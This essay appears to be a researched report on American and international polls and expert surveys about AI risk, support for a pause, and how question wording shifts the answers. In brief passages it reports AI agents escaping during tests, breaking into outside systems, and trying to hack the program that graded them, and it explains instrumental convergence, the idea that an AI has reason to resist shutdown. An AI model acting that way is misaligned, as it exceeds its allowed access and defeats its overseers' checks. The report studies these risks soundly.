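The change is clearer on the most extreme danger, AI ending humanity. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about it. The latest figures, in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, are 61 percent and 44 percent. One plausible reason for the gap is that a Republican president now opposes slowing AI down, but none of these polls tests that.

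Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the totals were 89 and 78 percent. In Annenberg's summer poll, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. So a politician who wants to slow AI would find worried voters in both parties, at least for now.

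### People who use AI and people who don't

People who use AI often are less negative about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of those who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, and 9 percent expected a positive one. Among those who had used it many times or almost every day, 29 percent expected a negative effect and 29 percent a positive one. YouGov (2026) found a similar pattern in March. Of those who had seen someone else use AI but had never used it themselves, 62 percent expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society.

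Using AI may reassure people, but those who dislike it may also avoid it, and these surveys can't distinguish between the two effects. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The worry therefore doesn't come mainly from people who know little about AI. Annenberg found that 63 percent of frequent users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, slightly below the 68 percent of all adults.

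### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with a median of 34 percent across the countries. About half of adults in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were also more concerned than excited, but only 16 percent were in South Korea. South Koreans use a lot of advanced technology, so using it doesn't necessarily make people as worried as Americans are.

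Worry about work is more widespread. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, people had mixed feelings about AI in general but were pessimistic about its effect on jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

Neither of these comparisons is much use for understanding China, which was not one of the 25 countries in 2025. In a 2024 Ipsos international poll that did include China, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. There are reasons to be careful with this gap. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and well-off than the country as a whole. Some people in China may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. And someone can think that AI products are useful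 on balance and still fear where the technology is heading.

If people in China really are this much more relaxed about AI, their leaders face less public pressure to slow down than American politicians do. That would support the fear that China would keep developing AI during an American pause, but only weakly, because the Communist Party doesn't need to win elections and has its own reasons to worry about losing control of AI.

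### Why so few voters rank AI first

The Argument also asked the voters it polled to name their top two issues, and only 6 percent included AI. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

Subtracting that quarter from the 27 percent who thought extinction was likely leaves about 2 percent who expected it and also put AI in their top two. That is about one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. The published percentages are too rounded to show whether this small difference is real, but they do show that voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

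One possible explanation is that people don't mean what they tell pollsters about extinction. There is some evidence that people don't answer questions about AI at random. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice, about four months apart, and their answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The correlation was 0.66 for how often they used AI, a fact about their own lives. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, though, and people may hold that opinion less firmly.

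But voters could be sincerely worried about AI and still not name it, because each could name only two issues. The bus driver in the earlier example, who was very worried about AI but ranked it ninth, would have left it out. She might also expect the catastrophe to be 30 years away, while her rent is due on Friday. Even if she wanted to base her vote on AI, she might not know whom to vote for, since NBC News found that voters didn't trust either party to handle the problems AI will create. Jain's title overstates the case by saying these voters "don't care".

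Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Quinnipiac's March poll fits this view, with nearly half of adults saying AI affected their daily lives only a little or not at all. Jain compares AI to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. If AI is similar, its low ranking today is a poor guide to how voters would react to a disaster.

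Other pollsters found different issues at the top before the November 2026 midterm elections. Gallup asked about 11 issues in October. The economy and healthcare were each called extremely important by half of Americans, and the situation in Iran by 47 percent, according to the Chinese news report *最新民调：美国选民对中期选举关注度创历史新高* (每经网, 2026). These percentages add up to more than 100, so people could call several issues extremely important, but AI still didn't make the top three. Saad adds that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did.

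*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the 3,917 registered voters Pew surveyed between September 28 and October 4 too put the economy first. Clear majorities in both parties also said the future of democracy was very important to their vote. It was hard for any other issue to get attention that year. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) describes growing unhappiness with both the economy and the conflict with Iran.

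AP-NORC's polls show especially clearly that people can worry about AI without ranking it among their main concerns. A month after AP-NORC reported that nearly two thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well above AI.

AI may become a bigger political issue because of living costs, since even voters who never think about superintelligence pay electricity bills. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent between its spring and summer surveys, although opinions about AI's effect on the country barely changed. When Quinnipiac asked opponents in March for their reasons, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise.

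## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace cofounded, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the published rounds, the typical researcher thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones but gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. These answers are evidence against the claim, sometimes made by people who think the public is too worried about AI, that the people who study and build it aren't worried.

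The largest published round took place in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Nearly all of them assigned probabilities totalling 100 percent to five possible long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. They also each answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

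| What the question asked for | Median answer | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI better than people at every task has an extremely bad effect | 5% | 38% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that they do so within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Chance that people's inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 51% |

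The median in the last row is twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely. The answers to the two questions hardly differ. Many people answered in round numbers, and the share who gave at least 10 percent was just under half for the general question and just over half for the one about losing control, so the median jumped from 5 to 10 percent.

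Wording mattered far more when Grace and colleagues asked about timing. On average, researchers expected a 50 percent chance by 2047 that machines could outperform people at every task. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Researchers who had to supply a year also put the 50 percent point for tasks sooner, at 17 years away, than those who had to supply a probability, who put it 34 years away.

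Sixty-eight percent of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. More than half of researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, but 70 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49 percent in 2016.

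Researchers' average estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 percent in the 2022 survey to 9 percent in the 2023 survey, while concern among the American public was rising sharply.

### Why the mean is three times the median

Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers thought there was a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The 5 percent figure is the median answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent for the general question about extinction or disempowerment, which 1,321 people answered.

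Both numbers can come from the same answers. Suppose eleven researchers give these probabilities, in percent:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50, 75

The median is the sixth answer, 5 percent. The eleven answers add up to 179, so the mean is about 16.3 percent. Five of the eleven people, or 45 percent, gave at least 10 percent, close to the real survey's 47 percent. The two highest answers make up 125 of the 179 points. If the most worried person changed her answer from 75 to 25 percent, the mean would fall to about 11.7 percent and the median would stay at 5 percent.

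So a critic can quote the median and an advocate the mean, and both will be accurate. The median better describes a typical researcher, but the mean is more useful to someone who considers all eleven equally likely to be right, because it also reflects how worried the worried ones are.

### What newer surveys have found

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Only 35 percent chose slower progress than at the time, while 39 percent chose faster. The surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but researchers now seem much closer to the American public, most of whom want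 to slow or stop AI development.

The 2023 question included the assumption that any change in speed would affect every project equally. Under that assumption, a slowdown couldn't hand the lead to a less careful developer, but most researchers still didn't prefer a slowdown. Their reasons must therefore have been different, such as a belief that the benefits were worth hurrying for.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (September 2026) reported that most of the national security experts surveyed saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey.

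*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts usually see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. The 272 experts judged that each of 24 risks from AI had more than a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent and covered the same period, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70 percent. The real figure would be lower because the risks overlap, but few people who give 24 separate estimates of 5 percent are likely to have that total in mind. Experts' percentages are therefore easier to trust as a rough ranking than as a consistent set of probabilities.

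The survey that critics of extinction warnings are most likely to cite is *What are AI researchers worried about?*, which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London published in March 2026. The team asked researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3 percent of answers were about existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent). Of all 4,260 researchers in the analysis, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

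The 3 percent is compatible with the 5 percent median from AI Impacts, because a question about the single greatest worry measures something close to salience. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may well name misinformation, which is already happening. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted the answers into categories, points out that a larger group, 4 percent, worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. The team counted those answers separately, and another 1 percent were about people losing their agency. Together the three categories make up at most about 8 percent, since one answer could belong to several. So existential risk was a minority's main worry in 2024, but the study can't show how many others ranked it second or third.

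None of these surveys replaces the extinction estimates from 2023. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but still hadn't published the results by June 2026. In November, Kauk (2026) had to use the 2023 answers as the human benchmark in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The most quoted numbers about what researchers believe are therefore three years old and predate all the incidents in which models broke out of their tests.

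### Where experts and the public disagree

Experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, both conducted in the second half of 2024. Pew found the experts through AI conferences.

| Answer to Pew | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
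| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The experts were less worried than the public about jobs and relationships, but similarly worried about false information and bias. This may be because they see inaccurate and biased output in their own work, whereas mass unemployment from AI would depend on the economy as well as the technology. They may also feel more secure about their own careers. Majorities of both groups feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much.

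O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their survey of researchers with earlier surveys of the British public. Fewer than 1 percent of the researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public. But both groups chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

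The gap in optimism remained in 2026, though it looked smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events. In April and May, 57.5 percent of the experts and 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over 20 years, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). About two thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The institute's public panel is much more optimistic than Pew's sample, perhaps because people who agree to forecast AI every month are more interested in it than most.

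### Why experts disagree with one another

Some experts may be unworried about AI because they don't know the arguments for concern. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" means the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach that goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

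This doesn't prove that learning the arguments worries people, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. AI Impacts also found a much weaker connection in its larger survey. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else, and those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Unfamiliarity probably explains part of the disagreement, but people who know the arguments well also disagree.

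The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposite views on AI risk and had them discuss the question at length. The worried participants were all experts in the field, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much toward the other. They agreed more about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do severe damage to humanity in that time, such as a major fall in population, and the worried group gave a 40 percent chance.

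These skeptics expected advanced AI to become dangerous, but only much later, after people had had time to adapt. On this view, the danger is a reason for careful work over many decades but a poor argument for a pause now.

### Experts who think the danger is exaggerated

Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate of the probability of doom as 0 percent, compared with about 50 percent for Hinton and almost 100 percent for Yudkowsky. LeCun argues that language models understand the physical world poorly and can't really plan, so human-level AI will require a different design. He also thinks humans seek power because it helped their ancestors survive in groups, not because they are intelligent, and that engineers needn't give machines the same drive. He expects engineers to build in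 goals and limits and to improve these gradually, as they improved jet engines.

Other AI researchers shared LeCun's doubts about current methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of an AI research association in which 76 percent thought it unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence. But a system can be dangerous well before it matches people at everything. In 2026, language models broke into outside companies' systems, which didn't require a good understanding of the physical world.

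Stuart Russell answers the point about domination with instrumental convergence. A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if gaining power isn't one of its goals. LeCun has debated this argument with Russell and Bengio and rejects it, so Field's explanation doesn't apply to him. The agents that attacked Hugging Face offer Russell some support. They also tried to hack the program that graded them, so pursuing a good score could explain their behavior without any drive to dominate. The comparison with jet engines assumes that engineers will survive their mistakes and learn from them, which people worried about extinction dispute.

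In 2015, Andrew Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He doesn't see a plausible way for AI to cause extinction and expects it to help people deal with threats such as pandemics and climate change. He also points out that people already control things far more powerful than any individual, such as companies and states, though imperfectly.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. Ng's comparison is also weaker now than in 2015, since it depends on the danger being far away. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter from AI company employees, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

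In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They expect a similar delay between AI being able to do something in a laboratory and people letting it do that in the world, because companies have to redesign their work, regulators have to approve risky uses, and a system that fails at small jobs is unlikely to be given important ones. The delay would leave time to find problems. They also think control depends on much more than getting a model's goals right. People can monitor a system, limit its access, audit it and build in ways to shut it off, as they do with other hazardous technologies.

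This is a good argument about AI in hospitals or courts, where somebody has to decide to adopt it. The argument is weaker for AI companies' internal use, because they can use a new model for their own research as soon as training ends. The models that escaped in 2026 did so during tests, before any customer had adopted them. The ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have prevented some of these escapes, but OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, so developers can't yet count on such controls.

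In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in a joint essay with Lifland and others from the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it were developed and deployed soon. They still disagreed about how soon that might happen. Narayanan, Kapoor, LeCun and Ng do not seem to have announced a larger change of mind in 2026.

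In September of that year, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had already put the chance of doom at about 50 percent, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023 and got answers from 15 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 and analyzed answers from about 4 percent. Low response rates can bias the results if the people who answer differ from those who don't, and worried researchers might be more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI.

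The critics have some reason for suspicion. Grace supports slowing AI down. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association whose members took the scaling survey, told Scientific American that he refused to take her survey because he thought its questions were slanted toward existential threats. If many skeptics did the same, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace describes how the group tried to limit self-selection in its survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the group paid respondents $50, and about 95 percent of those who started finished. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent, so an excess of worried volunteers can't explain that figure. Women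 responded less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, while researchers educated in Asia responded less often and saw more risk, so these two biases shift the results in opposite directions.

Self-selection has a much larger effect when nobody tries to prevent it. Before a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk, the median audience member gave extinction or disempowerment a 40 to 60 percent chance when asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of volunteer forecasters, three quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. In the AI Impacts survey, 38 percent of respondents gave them at least a 10 percent chance. Statements such as *Pacing the Frontier* are even more selective because only people who agree sign them, so they can't show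 what share of the signatories' colleagues agree.

Survey results also depend on who counts as an expert. More than three quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organizations, while companies build the most capable models and keep some private. Company employees know more about those models but may hesitate to criticize their employer, or may benefit from making its product sound powerful. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, is broader. Only 63 of the 277 experts in its *Wave 2* (2025) were computer scientists, and 97 worked at policy think tanks. An economist may be a better judge of AI's effect on jobs than someone who designs neural networks, but will usually know less about whether developers can control those networks.

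### Building AI and forecasting it

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. Researchers find out quickly whether a new training method works, but they get no such feedback on their estimates of the risk of human extinction. Those estimates also depend on what governments, companies and criminals do with AI, which is outside most researchers' expertise.

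These forecasters have a mixed record on the pace of AI. Over about 14 months in 2022 and 2023, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert's forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. By May 8, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. By contrast, the median 2025 forecasts by Epoch AI's volunteers for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This record makes it harder to dismiss these forecasters as people who always exaggerate, though it doesn't make their estimates of disaster accurate.

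In September, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) replies that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and she objects to putting numbers on extinction at all. Some evidence suggests that people's estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one experiment, a group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when it was shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

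Grace thinks this experiment shows little about her own respondents, because someone who believes the chance is one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5. She agrees that the estimates are unreliable but argues that policymakers have to guess about the future whatever they do. The answers also disprove the claim that nobody in the field is worried, as long as the researchers reported their own views honestly.

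The weight given to forecasting skill makes a large practical difference. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. In the earlier example about delayed medicine, a one-year delay saved lives on balance if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by about 0.4 percentage points. To do that, the delay would have to remove about an eighth of the danger if the experts' estimate is right, and nearly all of it if the superforecasters' is.

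The superforecasters have good records mainly on short-term political and economic questions, and they underestimated AI in the same tournament. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI achieved that result in July 2025. The superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact by more than the experts have. In the 2026 panel, they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, so their 2022 estimate of extinction risk may no longer reflect their views.

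## How question wording and political framing change the answers

Since the open letter of 2023, polls of Americans have generally found more support for pausing AI than opposition. The margin varies widely, partly because the polls describe the pause differently and offer different alternatives. Several of them come from groups that want AI regulated, so their wording deserves scrutiny.

### Three polls about a pause

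Soon after the letter came out, YouGov asked about a pause in three slightly different ways and found 58 to 61 percent in support and 19 to 23 percent opposed. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, tried a more neutral version. One of YouGov's questions had mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Elsey and Moss told their 2,444 respondents only that "some" had signed and that others disagreed. They found 51 percent in support and 25 percent opposed.

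Elsey and Moss thought their wording might explain why they found less support for a pause than YouGov did. But one of YouGov's versions had also included a short statement of opposition, and 60 percent still supported the pause. Another possible reason is that a fifth of Elsey and Moss's respondents chose a neutral answer. The two researchers worked for Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit that had no obvious reason to want a lower number, since it has close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI.

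The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the letter and now campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. On a separate question, 64 percent also said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

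According to the polling firm's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), people in this survey read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both benefits and risks. They read that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks". They also rated reasons for and against building it, including cures for disease and the extinction of humanity. Someone who has just considered extinction may be more willing to support a pause than someone who has not.

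Respondents could support several policies at once. Since 73 percent backed "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64 percent backed a pause, at least 37 percent must have backed both. Many people were probably expressing a general wish for caution rather than choosing a policy.

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors government oversight of advanced AI, made people choose. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters to pick between pairs of policies. One was a ban under which building AI more powerful than today's would be "made illegal for the time being", until research had proved that it would be safe. This is a pause in all but name. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives these results:

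| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban or required safety measures | 21% | 66% |
| Required safety measures or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell from 63 to 21 percent of voters when the alternative in the question changed. Campaigners for and against a ban could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them. The two results are consistent if most voters prefer safety rules to a ban, and a ban to no regulation.

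In its report on the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute writes that most of its policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. The questions about a ban were an exception, and did not tell respondents that a ban might be hard to enforce or that China might ignore it. The poll also described the safety measures as preventing bioweapons and loss of control, without mentioning any downsides. It is therefore hard to know how much support either policy would keep if respondents heard a good argument against it.

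### Asking about the danger

Wording matters just as much when pollsters ask about the danger. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 44 percent said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. When Elsey and Moss added a time limit, 9 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. When people had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent picked AI and 42 percent picked nuclear war.

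Elsey and Moss also asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, and 72 percent worried only a little or not at all. YouGov had instead asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, and 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned.

How a poll describes AI may also affect the answers. In an early 2023 Monmouth University poll that described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", only 9 percent expected more good than harm from it, while Elsey and Moss found that 48 percent did. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article based on interviews with 500 adults, gives the same explanation for why Ipsos, which asks about "products and services" that use AI, gets more favorable answers than Pew.

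But wording can't explain every difference between polls. Monmouth found that 55 percent of respondents supported having a federal agency regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Elsey and Moss asked almost the same question and found 70 percent support, but their opt-in sample from the website Prolific may not have been typical of the country.

### When the question mentions China

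The simplest way to measure the effect of mentioning China would be to ask half of a poll's sample about a pause and the other half about a pause while China continues. None of these polls did this, so the available comparisons are rougher.

When the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, it told people that opponents feared slower progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Fifty-five percent supported the standards and 26 percent opposed them. In a question about a formal safety review at home, which gave red tape and slower innovation as the opposing argument, 65 percent were in favor and 19 percent opposed. Fear of China may explain some of the difference, but so may a dislike of international agreements.

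Republicans supported the shared standards by 49 percent to 33 when the AI Policy Institute compared them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety. But when Fox News (2026) asked voters in May to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, about 6 in 10 Republicans chose acting independently. The wording may have raised support in both polls, since "independently" is an attractive word and the nuclear and aviation agreements sound sensible.

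Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, tested this more directly in April 2026 by asking 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules even if that could mean losing the lead to China. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. However, the report gives no percentages for this question, and stricter rules are a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

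The same firm had found a year earlier that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Other sponsors report similar preferences. In a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The campaign's members include actors and writers who could lose work to AI.

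The fairest test of the argument about rivals was a 2025 survey in which the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults on a treaty to ban weapons that can fire without human control. Experts from each side had checked that the arguments in the briefing were the strongest available. One argument against the treaty was that it could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74 percent favored it in the end, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

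So people can find the objection about less careful rivals convincing and still want restraint. But the treaty came with an international agency to enforce it, so the result is evidence of support for coordinated restraint. It is much weaker evidence about whether Americans would accept a pause by the United States alone.

Another problem with questions about losing the lead is that few Americans think their country has one. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead may not see what the United States would lose by pausing, or may want it to speed up to catch China.

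The way pollsters report answers can also make the same opinion look stronger or weaker. Pew reported that 43 percent of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) put the figure at 72 percent, counting everyone who rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. Including the 34 percent who called it somewhat important would have raised Pew's figure to 77 percent, while counting only the people who gave a 10 would have lowered RAND's to 37 percent.

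### Experiments on what people read

Comparing polls can't isolate the effect of framing, because the samples and dates also differ. Researchers avoid this problem by giving different texts to randomly chosen groups.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used this method to test the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, along with 1,500 people in Britain. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about catastrophe from AI, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in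 quality of writing.

Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be. People who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. People still thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

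This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers stop caring about bias. But people rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. A government has limited staff and money, so a ministry that sets up a team to study loss of control may have fewer people to study discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review, found the complaint largely unsupported, since attention to AI's immediate harms had not fallen and in some cases had grown.

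Longer texts can shift opinion about AI development. In May 2024, researchers gave about 1,700 Americans a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. On a seven-point scale, support for further development was 0.67 points lower among people who read about the risks than in a control group, but only 0.24 points higher among those who read about the benefits. Nobody read both articles, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a real debate.

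Public concern also depends on which risks a message mentions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and communications groups, found in message tests that concern rose when people read about more personal harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. They argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilize people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Because they have a practical interest in finding messages that work, they probably looked hard for them, but the most effective message isn't necessarily the most accurate.

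The experiment closest to the argument about China, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, is several years old. Researchers told Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read an article that urged the United States to stay ahead, some read Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and others read a similar warning that quoted Stephen Hawking on the good of humanity. Only Musk's warning clearly changed opinions, making people less willing to invest more in military AI.

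The article about staying ahead may have had little effect because everyone, including the control group, had already read that a race was beginning. A better design would have left the race out of what some participants read. People who wanted military investment were about as likely as others to want cooperation with China (the correlation was −0.05). Change Research found a similar mix of views years later.

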